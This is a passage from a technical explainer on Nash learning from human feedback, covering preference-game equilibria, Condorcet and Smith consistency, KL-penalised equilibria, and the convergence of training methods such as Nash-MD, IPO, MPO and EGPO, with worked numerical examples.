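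y₃ makes y₄ redundant. Both answers beat y₁ and lose to y₂ by the same margins, but y₃ also beats y₄. A policy that gave y₄ could therefore improve by giving y₃ instead.

Almost the same majorities arise in a population with three equal groups:

- One third rank y₁ over y₂ over y₃ over y₄.
- One third rank y₂ over y₃ over y₄ over y₁.
- One third rank y₃ over y₄ over y₁ over y₂.

The only difference from the table is that all three groups prefer y₃ to y₄. This example shows that the Smith set can contain an answer that everyone considers worse than another, so membership is a rather weak recommendation. The equilibrium is more selective and still puts one third on each of the first three answers. If everyone prefers y₃ to y₄, then y₃ does at least as well as y₄ against every rival, so no equilibrium puts any probability on y₄.

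In other cases, the sizes of the majorities determine which answer is left out. Suppose the majorities in the table point the same way, but five of them are only 55% and we vary the sixth, the share who prefer y₄ to y₁. Below 60%, the equilibrium is still one third each on y₁, y₂ and y₃. At 65%, it gives y₁ 20% of the time, y₂ 60% and y₄ 20%, and leaves out y₃. Both populations have the same four-answer cycle and Smith set.

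All four answers can have positive probability only if the margins satisfy an exact equation. Write m(ij) for the margin of answer i over answer j, which is negative if i loses. For the mix to break even against all four answers, we need

m(12) × m(34) − m(13) × m(24) + m(14) × m(23) = 0

In the example this happens only when exactly 60% prefer y₄ to y₁, and then there are infinitely many equilibria. An equilibrium with any even number of answers requires a similar equation to hold, so apart from such coincidences, the number is odd. These mixes have long been studied outside machine learning. *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2016) cites earlier work on random "tournament games", in which every pair of moves has a winner, and on a generalised version of scissors, paper and stone.

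Liu and colleagues observe that if there were many answers and a coin toss decided the majority between each pair, a single cycle would almost certainly run through all the answers. They take this as a sign that NLHF could preserve every answer. Such a cycle would put every answer in the Smith set, but the equilibrium could still give many of them zero probability. With an even number of answers, it would almost always omit at least one.

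### When one group becomes a majority

The theorem explains the earlier jump in the equilibrium: when the majority for C over A disappeared, A became a Condorcet winner. A growing group of supporters can cause the same jump. Suppose the group who rank A first in the 45/30/25 population grows at the expense of the group who rank C first, while the group who rank B first stays at 30%. The majority for A over B stays at 70%, because both the growing and shrinking groups prefer A to B. The majority for B over C grows, and the majority for C over A shrinks.

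| Rank A first | Rank B first | Rank C first | Equilibrium: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 45% | 30% | 25% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 49% | 30% | 21% | 58% | 2% | 40% |
| 49.9% | 30% | 20.1% | 59.8% | 0.2% | 40% |
| 51% | 30% | 19% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

As A's group approaches 50%, the equilibrium approaches 60% A and 40% C. C's share stays at 40% while its own group shrinks by a third, then drops to zero once A's group passes 50% and the equilibrium gives only A. B has almost disappeared by then, although it has 30% of first choices throughout.

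When the share of people who rank A first crosses 50%, the policy changes far more than its worst score does. If 49% rank A first, always giving A has a worst score of 49%, against C. If 51% rank A first, the old mix of 60% A and 40% C has a worst score of 49.6%. No alternative beats either policy by much, so there is little reason to prefer one based on worst scores. The choice between giving A 100% or 60% of the time may matter a great deal to users, but it depends on whether a majority ranks A first, which a developer would struggle to measure. Adding a KL penalty makes the change in policy gradual.

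### Exact ties

When A's group is exactly 50%, A and C tie. Any mix of A and C that gives A at least 60% of the time is then an equilibrium, including A alone. A policy that ever gives B loses to A, and one that gives C more than 40% of the time loses to B.

Both conclusions from the no-ties case fail here. A only draws with C, so it is not a Condorcet winner, but always giving A is an equilibrium. A mix of two answers can also be an equilibrium. The theorem from Duersch and colleagues still applies because it allows ties: a single-answer equilibrium exists if and only if some answer is unbeaten.

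Liu and colleagues defend the no-ties assumption on the grounds that an odd number of labellers cannot split evenly and that a more precise comparison can resolve any tie. This is mathematically reasonable, but how a tie is resolved can change the policy considerably. Suppose ten labellers form groups of five, three and two with the rankings used above, so that A and C tie exactly. If an eleventh labeller ranks A first, the equilibrium gives A every time. If the eleventh ranks C first, it gives A and C about 45% of the time each and B 9%. If the eleventh ranks B first, it gives A 64%, B 9% and C 27%.

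### Changing the payoff

The preference game uses the share of people who prefer an answer as its payoff, but a developer could use another function of that share. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask which functions preserve the properties described so far. They replace the share t with Ψ(t), where Ψ can be any fixed function, and consider the policy that solves

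max over π of min over π' of the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y'))

where y comes from π and y' from π'. Adding a constant to Ψ changes nothing. For some choices of Ψ, however, the game is no longer symmetric, so the two players may need different policies. The model to be trained takes the part of the player who maximises.

Shi and colleagues give exact conditions for three properties, again assuming no ties.

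| Property | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| Condorcet consistency: the policy gives only the Condorcet winner whenever there is one | Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t below ½, and Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for t above ½ |
| Condorcet consistency, and a mixed policy whenever there is no Condorcet winner | Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t below ½, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(½) for every t |
| Smith consistency: the policy gives only answers in the Smith set | Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t below ½, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) for every t |

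The conditions for mixing and Smith consistency assume that Ψ has no jump at one half. The conditions in the table get stricter from top to bottom, so a payoff that guarantees Smith consistency also guarantees the other two properties.

Condorcet consistency requires only that Ψ put losing shares below Ψ(½) and winning shares at or above it. Ψ need not rise steadily. Shi and colleagues apply this to preference models, which only approximate the true shares. If a model gives 50% whenever it compares an answer with itself and puts every other prediction on the correct side of 50%, the equilibrium still gives only the Condorcet winner, however far the predictions are from the true shares. This guarantee does not apply when a contest is close enough for the model to pick the wrong side.

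The condition for mixing prevents a less obvious failure. With Ψ(t) = log t, every losing share maps to a value below Ψ(½), which ensures Condorcet consistency. Suppose y₁, y₂ and y₃ form a cycle with majorities of two thirds, and each beats y₄ by 51 to 49. There is no Condorcet winner, and the policy that solves this game always gives y₄, even though y₄ loses to every other answer.

The logarithm penalises a loss more than it rewards an equally large win. Against an opponent who gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ equally often, any one of those three answers scores log(2/3), log(1/3) and log(1/2) a third of the time each, an average of about −0.73. Always giving y₄ scores log(0.49), or about −0.71, which is higher because a small, certain loss is penalised less than the cycle's mix of larger wins and losses. If Ψ instead satisfies the mixing condition, the maximising player can copy any opponent's policy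 and average at least Ψ(½). A single answer that loses to some rival can't guarantee that average, so it isn't the solution.

Squaring the share, Ψ(t) = t², satisfies the mixing condition but not the equality that Smith consistency requires, because it rewards a win more than it penalises an equally large loss. Shi and colleagues' proof uses six answers in two cycles of three, with every answer in one cycle beating every answer in the other. If majorities are two thirds within each cycle and 51% between them, squaring makes the policy choose from the losing cycle about 23% of the time. The maximising player gains from choosing an answer in the same cycle as the opponent's, where majorities are larger, while the opponent gains from avoiding this, so both end up using both cycles.

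### Why log-odds qualify

The log-odds of a share t are Ψ(t) = log(t/(1 − t)). They are zero at one half and negative below it. Swapping the two answers only changes the sign, since log((1 − t)/t) = −log(t/(1 − t)). So Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 0 = 2Ψ(½), and the log-odds meet all three conditions as long as no share is exactly 0 or 1.

Using log-odds as the payoff also connects the game to RLHF. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds of a contest are the difference between the two answers' scores. A player's average payoff is then the average score of their answers minus the average score of the opponent's. Whatever the opponent does, the best response is to give the answer with the highest score, as RLHF without a penalty would. Shi and colleagues therefore describe the log-odds game as a natural generalisation of RLHF to populations that the Bradley–Terry model does not fit.

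In the 45/30/25 population, the log-odds of the three majorities are about 0.85 for A over B, 1.10 for B over C and 0.20 for C over A. Using these instead of the margins in the formula for a cycle of three gives 51.2% A, 9.3% B and 39.5% C, very close to the original equilibrium. The two payoffs differ more when some majorities are nearly unanimous. A 99% majority has about two and a half times the margin of a 70% majority, but more than five times its log-odds. With only a few labels per pair, an observed share can easily be 100%, which makes the log-odds infinite. Shi and colleagues mention earlier work by Azar and colleagues, who applied a function Ψ to preferences without using a game and chose raw shares to avoid overfitting.

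Smith consistency does not determine which answers within the Smith set appear in the equilibrium, or in what proportions. Shi and colleagues show that Kreweras's payoff, which counts only wins, draws and losses, is also Smith consistent, even though it jumps at one half. In the four-answer cycle with five majorities of 55% and one of 65%, the equilibrium under Kreweras's payoff gives y₃ one third of the time and never gives y₄, whereas under raw shares it gives y₄ 20% of the time and never gives y₃. A developer who switches payoffs can therefore replace one answer with another while keeping every guarantee in the table. Shi and colleagues also prove that no smooth Ψ can make the probabilities match the Bradley–Terry proportions that supporters of preference matching want.

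### Preference models that contradict themselves

Unlike the true shares, a preference model's two predictions for a pair may not add up to 100%, because the model reads the answers in a particular order and can respond differently when they are swapped. For example, it might predict that 64% prefer y to y' in one order and that 30% prefer y' to y in the other, for a total of 94%. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use, including the one from Munos and colleagues, do not guarantee a total of 100%. When the total differs from 100%, the equality needed for Smith consistency can fail.

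Suppose that the model makes these 64% and 30% predictions for every contest in a cycle of y₁, y₂ and y₃, correctly predicts that each of them beats y₄ by 51 to 49, and gives 50% when comparing an answer with itself. Every prediction is on the correct side of 50%. If the opponent gives the three answers in the cycle equally often, each of those answers has an average predicted score of (64 + 30 + 50)/3 = 48%, while y₄ scores 49%. The maximising player therefore always gives y₄, just as with the logarithm, although y₄ is outside the Smith set and loses to every other answer.

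If the model favors whichever answer comes first by the same number of points in every prediction, including comparisons of an answer with itself, this only adds a constant to the payoff and the solution stays the same. Errors that vary from contest to contest can change the solution, and the errors here do vary, since the totals fall short only in the lopsided contests.

One remedy is to query the model in both orders and average the prediction for y with one minus the prediction for y'. In the example, this gives (64 + 70)/2 = 67% for the winner of each contest in the cycle and 33% for the loser. The predictions for the two orders now add up to one, and the equilibrium returns to one third each on y₁, y₂ and y₃. Averaging doubles the number of queries and makes the predictions consistent with each other, but not necessarily accurate.

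## Training a language model towards the equilibrium

A language model has too many possible answers for a linear programme to find the equilibrium, so training samples a few answers at a time and changes the model's parameters in small steps towards the equilibrium.

Munos and colleagues describe a typical step. The model in training writes an answer y, and an opponent writes an answer y′ to the same prompt. The preference model estimates P(y ≻ y′), and training adjusts the parameters to make y more probable, or less probable if this quantity is negative:

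P(y ≻ y′) − ½ − τ × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π_ref is the reference model. The last term comes from the KL penalty and limits further increases in an answer's probability once it is far above its reference probability. One comparison provides little information, but the average of P(y ≻ y′) over many samples gives the share of people who prefer y to an answer from the opponent, without requiring a list of the opponent's possible answers.

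The opponent could be the reference model, the current model, an earlier version or a blend of these. This choice largely determines whether training settles at the equilibrium, circles it or ends up somewhere else.

### The equilibrium with a KL penalty

As in RLHF, the penalty keeps the policy near answers on which the fitted model is likely to be accurate. Munos and colleagues add that developers may want to stay close to a model they know to be safe. Each player pays for moving its own policy, so the first player's payoff against an opponent π′ is

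P(π ≻ π′) − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ × KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

Suppose that the opponent's policy is fixed. Its penalty is then a constant, and the first player has to maximise the average of P(y ≻ π′) minus its own penalty. This is the RLHF problem with an answer's share against the opponent in place of its score, so the best response is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(P(y ≻ π′)/τ). At the equilibrium both players use the same policy, so that policy must be the best response to itself:

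π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ)

The policy appears on both sides of the equation, so we have to solve for it. Munos and colleagues prove that exactly one solution exists, even when ties would allow several equilibria if there were no penalty. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this solution as a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995 to describe players who choose better moves more often but not every time.

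The table gives the solution for the 45/30/25 population when the reference model gives A, B and C equal probability. The last column shows how the policy does against its strongest rival, which in the first three rows is a policy that always gives A.

| Penalty τ | A | B | C | Share who prefer the policy to its strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 34% | 31% | 44.8% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 24% | 25% | 46.4% |
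| 0.01 | 52% | 11% | 37% | 49.7% |
| approaching 0 | 50% | 10% | 40% | 50% |

With a penalty, a majority can prefer another policy to the equilibrium policy. This is the main objection that Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) raise in *COMAL* to methods that stop at the penalised equilibrium. The equilibrium policy loses only narrowly when τ is small, but a small τ also makes training harder.

The penalty can also produce variety where people agree. With only two answers, A and B, the equation simplifies to

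π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp(m/τ)

where m is A's margin over B, meaning the share who prefer A minus one half. Suppose that everyone prefers A, so that m is ½, and the reference model gives the two answers equally often. The equilibrium still gives B 38% of the time with τ = 1, and 0.7% with τ = 0.1. If 60% prefer A, it gives B 27% of the time with τ = 0.1, although A is a Condorcet winner. A trained model that gives several answers may therefore have kept them from its reference model. The theorem that an equilibrium holds either one answer or at least three, when there are no ties, describes the limit as τ approaches zero.

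For any positive τ, every answer that the reference model can produce keeps some probability, and any answer it can't produce stays at zero. Because shares lie between 0 and 1, the penalty also keeps training from changing the odds between two answers by more than a factor of exp(1/τ), which is about 2.7 for τ = 1 and 22,000 for τ = 0.1.

### Why plain self-play circles the equilibrium

The simplest opponent is the current model. In plain self-play without a penalty, each round raises the probability of answers that do well against the current policy:

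π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) × exp(η × P(y ≻ π_old))

The step size η controls how much the policy changes in each round. This update rule is called multiplicative weights, or mirror descent with a KL distance. If there is a Condorcet winner, the rule converges to it when the steps are small enough, because the winner's probability then rises in every round. If there is no Condorcet winner, the policy can keep cycling without converging.

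The 45/30/25 population shows how. Substituting its margins into the rule gives the changes in two log-odds:

- log(p(A)/p(C)) changes by ½η × (p(B) − 10%)
- log(p(B)/p(C)) changes by ½η × (50% − p(A))

So A gains on C whenever B has more than its equilibrium share of 10%, and B gains on C whenever A has less than its equilibrium share of 50%. From equal probabilities, A gains on C until B falls below 10%. A is then well above 50%, so B keeps losing probability relative to C. C grows until A falls below 50%, B recovers, and the cycle repeats. The table follows the policy with η = 4. The average in each row includes every policy from round 0 to that round.

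| Round | Current policy: A | B | C | Average policy: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 76.8% | 11.4% | 11.8% | 54.8% | 25.8% | 19.4% |
| 10 | 79.3% | 0.9% | 19.8% | 66.9% | 15.5% | 17.6% |
| 15 | 60.6% | 0.2% | 39.3% | 67.6% | 10.7% | 21.7% |
| 20 | 36.5% | 0.3% | 63.2% | 62.4% | 8.2% | 29.3% |
| 25 | 18.1% | 2.8% | 79.1% | 55.2% | 6.9% | 37.9% |
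| 30 | 13.1% | 48.5% | 38.4% | 48.4% | 9.5% | 42.1% |

After one loop, the average policy is close to the equilibrium of 50%, 10% and 40%, although none of the policies in the table is. The total change in log(p(A)/p(C)) is ½η times the sum, over the steps, of B's probability minus 10%. If the log-odds end near where they started, the positive and negative terms in that sum must nearly cancel, so B's average is near 10%. The same reasoning applied to the other log-odds shows that A's average is near 50%.

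The current policy, meanwhile, never gets closer to the equilibrium π\*, if we measure the distance by KL(π\* ‖ π). One step changes this distance by

log(average of exp(η × P(y ≻ π_old)) over answers from π_old) − η × P(π\* ≻ π_old)

In this population the equilibrium policy wins half the time against every policy, so the second term is η/2. The first term is at least η/2, because the log of an average exponential is at least the average exponent, and π_old scores one half on average against itself. So the distance never falls, and it rises unless all three answers do equally well against the current policy. Smaller steps slow the growth but don't reverse it. With suitably chosen step sizes, the average of the policies still converges.

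A developer who deploys only the last model gets the current policy rather than the average. If training had stopped at round 25, 66% of people would have preferred a policy that always gave B. To deploy the average, the developer would have to keep all the models and choose one at random for each prompt. Many researchers, including Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, therefore look for "last-iterate" convergence, in which the latest policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

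### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues' method, Nash-MD, achieves last-iterate convergence to the penalised equilibrium. Its opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference model. Each round has three steps:

1. Form the blend π_mix(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) × π_ref(y)^(ητ). This is a geometric mixture, which averages log-probabilities instead of probabilities.
2. Find each answer's share against the blend, P(y ≻ π_mix).
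3. Set the new policy to π_new(y) ∝ π_mix(y) × exp(η × P(y ≻ π_mix)).

The blend is both the opponent and the starting point for the new policy. Munos and colleagues prove that each round satisfies

new distance ≤ (1 − ητ) × old distance + 2η²

where the distance is KL(π\* ‖ π) and π\* is now the penalised equilibrium. If η stays fixed, the bound shrinks only to about 2η/τ. They therefore reduce the step size over time, with η = 2/(τ(t + 2)) in round t, and obtain a distance of at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T rounds.

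For the 45/30/25 population, with τ = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, this schedule starts in round 0 with a blend that is just the reference model. The new policy then gives A 49.3% of the time, B 35.3% and C 15.4%. In round 1 the reference model has a weight of two thirds, so the blend is about 39% A, 35% B and 26% C, and the new policy is about 54% A, 30% B and 16% C. Later rounds give the reference model less weight, and the policy approaches the equilibrium of 51% A, 24% B and 25% C. The theorem guarantees a distance below 0.01 only after about 80,000 rounds.

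The unusual opponent may not be necessary. Self-play with the penalty starts from the same blend in step 3 but measures shares against the current policy. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues prove that if η is at most τ/(τ² + 0.5), each round multiplies the distance by at most 1 − ητ/2. For τ = 0.1 and the largest allowed step, this guarantees that the distance halves about every 70 rounds and, in our example, falls below 0.01 after about 190 rounds. For τ = 0.01, the guaranteed halving time is about 6,900 rounds. The penalty turns the outward spiral into an inward one, which is slower when the penalty is weaker.

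Both theorems assume that the update can set each answer's probability separately and exactly. It can't do this in a neural network, where the probabilities all depend on the same parameters. Sampling from Nash-MD's blend also takes a lot of computation. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) left Nash-MD out of their language-model experiments for this reason, estimating that the available implementation would need around 1,000 hours of processor time per configuration.

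### Win rates as rewards

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) introduced a method called SPO that turns self-play into ordinary reinforcement learning. Because the game is symmetric, a single model can play both sides. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a preference model compares them. Each answer's reward is the proportion of the other answers it beats, so an answer that beats three of four others gets a reward of 0.75.

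This reward depends on the current policy, unlike a score from a reward model. In the 45/30/25 population, A earns a high reward when the model often gives B and a lower one when it often gives C. SPPO, a related method, also updates the policy from estimated win rates, but fits the multiplicative-weights update directly.

Both methods aim at the equilibrium without a penalty, and their guarantees cover the average policy. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, compare methods by the duality gap, which in this game is twice the amount by which the best rival's share exceeds one half. The gap is zero at an equilibrium and 32 points for the round-25 policy in the self-play table. By their account, SPO and SPPO need a number of rounds roughly proportional to 1/ε² to bring the average policy's gap down to ε, so halving the gap takes about four times as many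 rounds. ONPO, which uses "optimistic" updates based on a prediction of the opponent's next move, needs about 1/ε rounds, also for the average policy.

### Regression on pairs of answers

Many methods avoid estimating win rates by fitting differences between two answers. If we take the logarithm of the equation for the penalised equilibrium and subtract it for two answers, the rescaling constant cancels:

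log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)) = (P(y ≻ π) − P(y′ ≻ π))/τ

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses a loss of this form. In its online version, the current model writes both y and y′, a judge picks one, and training reduces the square of

log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)) − (result − ½)/τ

where the result is 1 if the judge picks y and 0 otherwise. When preferences form a cycle, no policy fits every pair. If we add up the log-ratio differences around the cycle in the 45/30/25 population, they cancel to zero, whereas the average targets add up to 0.5/τ. This is the contradiction that rules out scores. Online IPO can still find the equilibrium because both answers come from the current model, so the average pull on an answer depends on its share against the whole policy.

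The original, offline form of IPO uses a fixed set of answers instead. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the policy then learns a best response to a fixed opponent, with no guarantee against stronger opponents. In the 45/30/25 population, if the fixed opponent gives A, B and C equally often, offline IPO ends up always giving A, the Borda choice, as τ approaches zero.

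Tiapkin and colleagues showed that online IPO is the same algorithm as self-play with the sampled update described at the start of this section, apart from a constant factor and a limit on extreme values. They also proved that its last policy converges when answers share parameters, a case that earlier theorems mostly did not cover. The proof requires the penalty to be strong enough relative to how quickly the policy responds to parameter changes. It also assumes that the loss is steep enough to guide training whenever the policy is far from a best response. These conditions hold for some simple parameterisations, but nobody has shown that they hold for a large language model.

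Tiapkin and colleagues could not say whether the method needs the condition on the penalty or only their proof does. In a synthetic game with a neural-network policy, online IPO and the other existing methods they tried did not improve steadily, which suggests the instability is real.

Two further methods repeat the regression in rounds. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) replaces explicit win-rate estimates with a regression target, and Cai and colleagues place it among the methods whose average policy converges. Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) draws pairs from the current model, collects judgements, and fits the next model so that its log-odds match one step of penalised self-play. Its last policy converges to the penalised equilibrium, at a rate Zhou and colleagues give as roughly 1/T. They add that the proof assumes no policy along the way moves far from the reference model, an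 assumption they consider hard to verify or enforce.

### Reaching the equilibrium without a penalty

Wang and colleagues designed magnetic preference optimisation (MPO) to combine a stable last policy with the 50% guarantee. MPO trains towards the penalised equilibrium, makes the resulting policy the new reference model, and repeats. The penalty stays in place, but it now keeps the policy close to a recent version of itself rather than to the original model. COMAL works in almost the same way.

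Solving the penalised game exactly each time with τ = 0.1, starting from equal probabilities, gives these policies for the 45/30/25 population:

| Reference updates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 51% | 24% | 25% |
| 2 | 61% | 14% | 25% |
| 3 | 63% | 8% | 29% |
| 4 | 60% | 6% | 34% |
| 5 | 55% | 5% | 40% |
| 6 | 50% | 6% | 44% |
| 7 | 46% | 7% | 47% |

The policy still circles, but inwards towards the equilibrium, and by the seventh update its KL distance from the equilibrium is about 7% of its starting value. Plain self-play measures shares against the old policy, so the shares are out of date once the policy moves. Here, each new policy is the best response to itself, given the pull towards the previous one.

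Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues prove that the distance never increases from one update to the next, for any positive τ, and that the last policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game. They assume that every penalised game is solved exactly and that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every answer the initial model can produce.

The second assumption is restrictive. It fails whenever one of several possible answers is a Condorcet winner, because the only equilibrium then gives the others no probability. Without ties, it also almost always fails when the number of possible answers is even. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, though COMAL may well converge in them. Wang and colleagues state a similar result for MPO that requires only that the starting policy give every answer some probability. They also extend it to approximate solutions of the penalised games.

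Moving the reference model also makes the penalty less effective at its original purpose. A preference model may be less accurate on texts unlike the original model's answers, and repeated updates can move the policy towards such texts. The 50% guarantee then applies to the preference model's predictions, which may differ from what people prefer.

### Looking one step ahead

Extragradient methods reduce the problem of out-of-date shares with less computation. EGPO first takes a trial step and measures each answer's share against the trial policy. It then returns to the starting point and takes the real step using those shares. Near the equilibrium of the 45/30/25 population, with no penalty and η = 4, one round of plain self-play increases the KL distance by about 8%, while one extragradient round reduces it by about 7%.

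Zhou and colleagues prove that, with a penalty, the last policy's distance from the equilibrium shrinks each round to at most 1 − ητ times its previous value. Random errors in the estimated shares leave some distance, which grows with the size of the errors. If the reference model gives every answer equal probability and τ is small enough, the last policy also comes within a gap of ε of the original equilibrium after a number of rounds roughly proportional to 1/(ηε).

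These theorems again assume a separate parameter for every answer. They also require the step size η to be at most 1/(τ + 2N + 1), where N is the number of possible answers. For three answers and τ = 0.1, the largest allowed step is about 0.14. For the 10^470 possible texts of 100 fragments mentioned earlier, it is so small that the guarantee is useless in practice. The exact algorithm also compares answers drawn with equal probability from all possible texts, most of which are gibberish. Zhou and colleagues instead drew answers from the current model with its randomness increased.

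Tiapkin and colleagues found that EGPO's trial step did not stabilise training in their neural-network game. Their method, Nash Prox, penalises distance from both the fixed reference model and a slowly updated copy of the current model. The copy adds stability without changing the target, the penalised equilibrium. They prove last-iterate convergence without the condition on the penalty's strength, for parameterisations that satisfy their other assumptions. In the general case with many prompts, the number of comparisons grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error ε could take sixteen times as many. The theorem covers a version that solves each stage to a set accuracy before updating the copy, but the practical version updates the copy continuously.

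### More than two players

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (MNPO, 2025) extends INPO to games with several opponents, which can be earlier versions of the model or different models. MNPO raises the probability of answers with a higher average advantage over these opponents. According to the paper's analysis, the joint empirical distribution, which records how often each combination of choices has occurred during training, converges to a Nash equilibrium among n players. This guarantee applies to the history of play rather than to the last model alone.

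Adding players doesn't necessarily change the equilibrium. If each player's payoff is its average win rate against the others, a policy shared by all players is an equilibrium exactly when it is one in the two-player game. The extra opponents may still affect training, because a policy trained to beat several past versions is less likely to exploit weaknesses found only in the latest one. If players have different policies or payoffs, the equilibrium can differ, and the two-player guarantee of a win rate of at least one half no longer follows.

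### Finding answers the model rarely gives

Many of these convergence theorems assume the preference shares are known, but a developer learns them only for answers that the model produces. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) construct a game in which this limitation makes INPO likely to stay far from the equilibrium unless it collects a number of samples that grows exponentially with 1/τ.

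The penalised equilibrium can raise an answer's odds by a factor of up to exp(1/τ), so an answer that the reference model almost never gives can be common at the equilibrium. Training that samples from its own model may not come across that answer. In Nan and colleagues' game with τ = 0.01, INPO fails with a probability of at least one half if it uses fewer than about nine billion samples. With τ = 0.1, the same bound rules out almost no sample sizes. The game is a worst case, and ordinary prompts may be easier.

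Nan and colleagues' remedy, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), trains an additional policy to find opponents in parts of the game that the data cover poorly. In each round, ENPO compares this explorer's answers with those of earlier policies, then fits the next policy with an extra term that favours the model's own recent answers, which keeps the update stable. They prove that ENPO approaches the penalised equilibrium without the exponential factor. A variant called BENPO, which needs additional idealised computations, keeps the total gap over T rounds to the order of log T.

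These results assume a finite set of candidate policies that includes the reference model, the equilibrium and the target policies of the updates. They also assume a limit on how much the candidates' probabilities can differ. For language models, Nan and colleagues use a simpler version called DENPO, which replaces the search for an explorer with an approximation.

### Computing a mix for each prompt

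*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) leaves the model's parameters unchanged. For each prompt, its Best-of-Nash method samples N answers, compares every pair with a preference model, and solves the linear programme for the equilibrium among those answers. It then draws one answer from the resulting mix. This works even when a developer can query a model but not retrain it. However, the whole procedure must be repeated for every prompt, and 32 sampled answers make 496 pairs to compare.

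Best-of-Nash can return only answers that appear in its sample. Suppose a model gives A, B and C equally often in the 45/30/25 population, and the method samples three answers. All three appear only 22% of the time. Otherwise, the sample contains one or two distinct answers, and the method returns one of them with certainty. Over many samples, it returns A about 37% of the time, B 28% and C 35%, which is far from the equilibrium of 50%, 10% and 40%. With ten answers per sample, all three appear about 95% of the time.

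Hosseini and colleagues bound the duality gap by 3 × ε × C, where ε is the preference model's typical error on the original model's answers and C measures how well those answers cover the possibilities. The bound applies when N is at least 4 × log(2/ε) × C. Their definition makes C equal to one divided by the probability of the rarest possible answer. For three equally likely answers, C is 3, so with an error of two percentage points, the bound requires 56 samples and limits the gap to 18 points. For complete texts, C is so large that the bound is useless unless we count only a small set of distinct messages. They also prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

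The second method, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear programme with repeated self-play among the sampled answers and returns the average of the policies from all the rounds. This average is easy to compute because each policy is just a list of N probabilities, whereas averaging a series of large models would be impractical. The gap is at most 5 × ε × C after enough rounds, under the same condition on N.

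## Two rival views: a regularised reward, and answers in proportion to supporters

Suppose a prompt has two answers, A and B, and 60% of people prefer A. NLHF without a penalty always gives A, because A is a Condorcet winner, and the 40% who prefer B never get their preferred answer. Some researchers think a model should give B part of the time. One proposal keeps the reward model and changes the penalty used in training. Another doesn't use scores and is meant to make the model give each answer in proportion to the number of people who prefer it.

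### Preference collapse

A 2024 paper led by Jiancong Xiao, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, uses the term "preference collapse" for training that almost entirely discards a minority's preferences. According to Shi and colleagues, the paper argues that it is unwise to disregard 49% of labellers because 51% prefer a different answer. Its alternative target is the preference-matching policy, which gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), where r(y) is the answer's Bradley–Terry score. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the policy's odds of giving one answer rather than another equal the odds that people prefer the first to the second.

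The table compares this target with the other methods when 60% prefer A and the reference model gives A and B equal probability.

| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Preference matching | 60% | 40% |
| NLHF with τ = 0.1 | 73% | 27% |
| RLHF with τ = 0.1 | 98% | 2% |
| NLHF or RLHF without a penalty | 100% | 0% |

The 98% follows from the formula for penalised RLHF, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(y)/τ). A 60% share means odds of 1.5, and dividing the scores by τ raises those odds to the power 1/τ. With τ = 0.1 they become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which is 98%. A 51% majority would get 60% of the answers with τ = 0.1 and 98% with τ = 0.01. The KL penalty therefore still allows collapse, and its strength only determines how large a majority must be before the minority's answer nearly disappears.

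### Replacing the KL penalty with entropy

Preference-matching RLHF changes the penalty so that the best policy is the preference-matching one. An entropy term does this. The entropy of a policy is the average of −log π(y) over its answers. It is zero if the policy always gives the same answer and largest if all answers are equally likely. Training then maximises

(average score of the answers) + (entropy of the policy)

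To find the best policy, let p(y) = exp(r(y))/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(r(y)) over all answers. Then r(y) = log p(y) + log Z, and substituting this into the objective gives

average of [r(y) − log π(y)] = log Z − KL(π ‖ p)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL distance is never negative and is zero only when π equals p, so the best policy is π(y) = p(y), which is proportional to exp(r(y)).

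The usual KL penalty already includes an entropy term, because KL(π ‖ reference) equals minus the entropy of π minus the average log-probability that the reference model gives to the policy's answers. RLHF is therefore the same as preference matching when τ = 1 and the reference model gives every answer the same probability. Developers often use a much smaller τ, such as the 0.1 and 0.01 that Kim and colleagues used in their language-model experiments. Reference models also favour some answers over others. If the reference model gives B 90% of the time, RLHF with τ = 1 gives A only 14% of the time, although 60% of people prefer A. The entropy version ignores the reference model and gives A 60% of the time.

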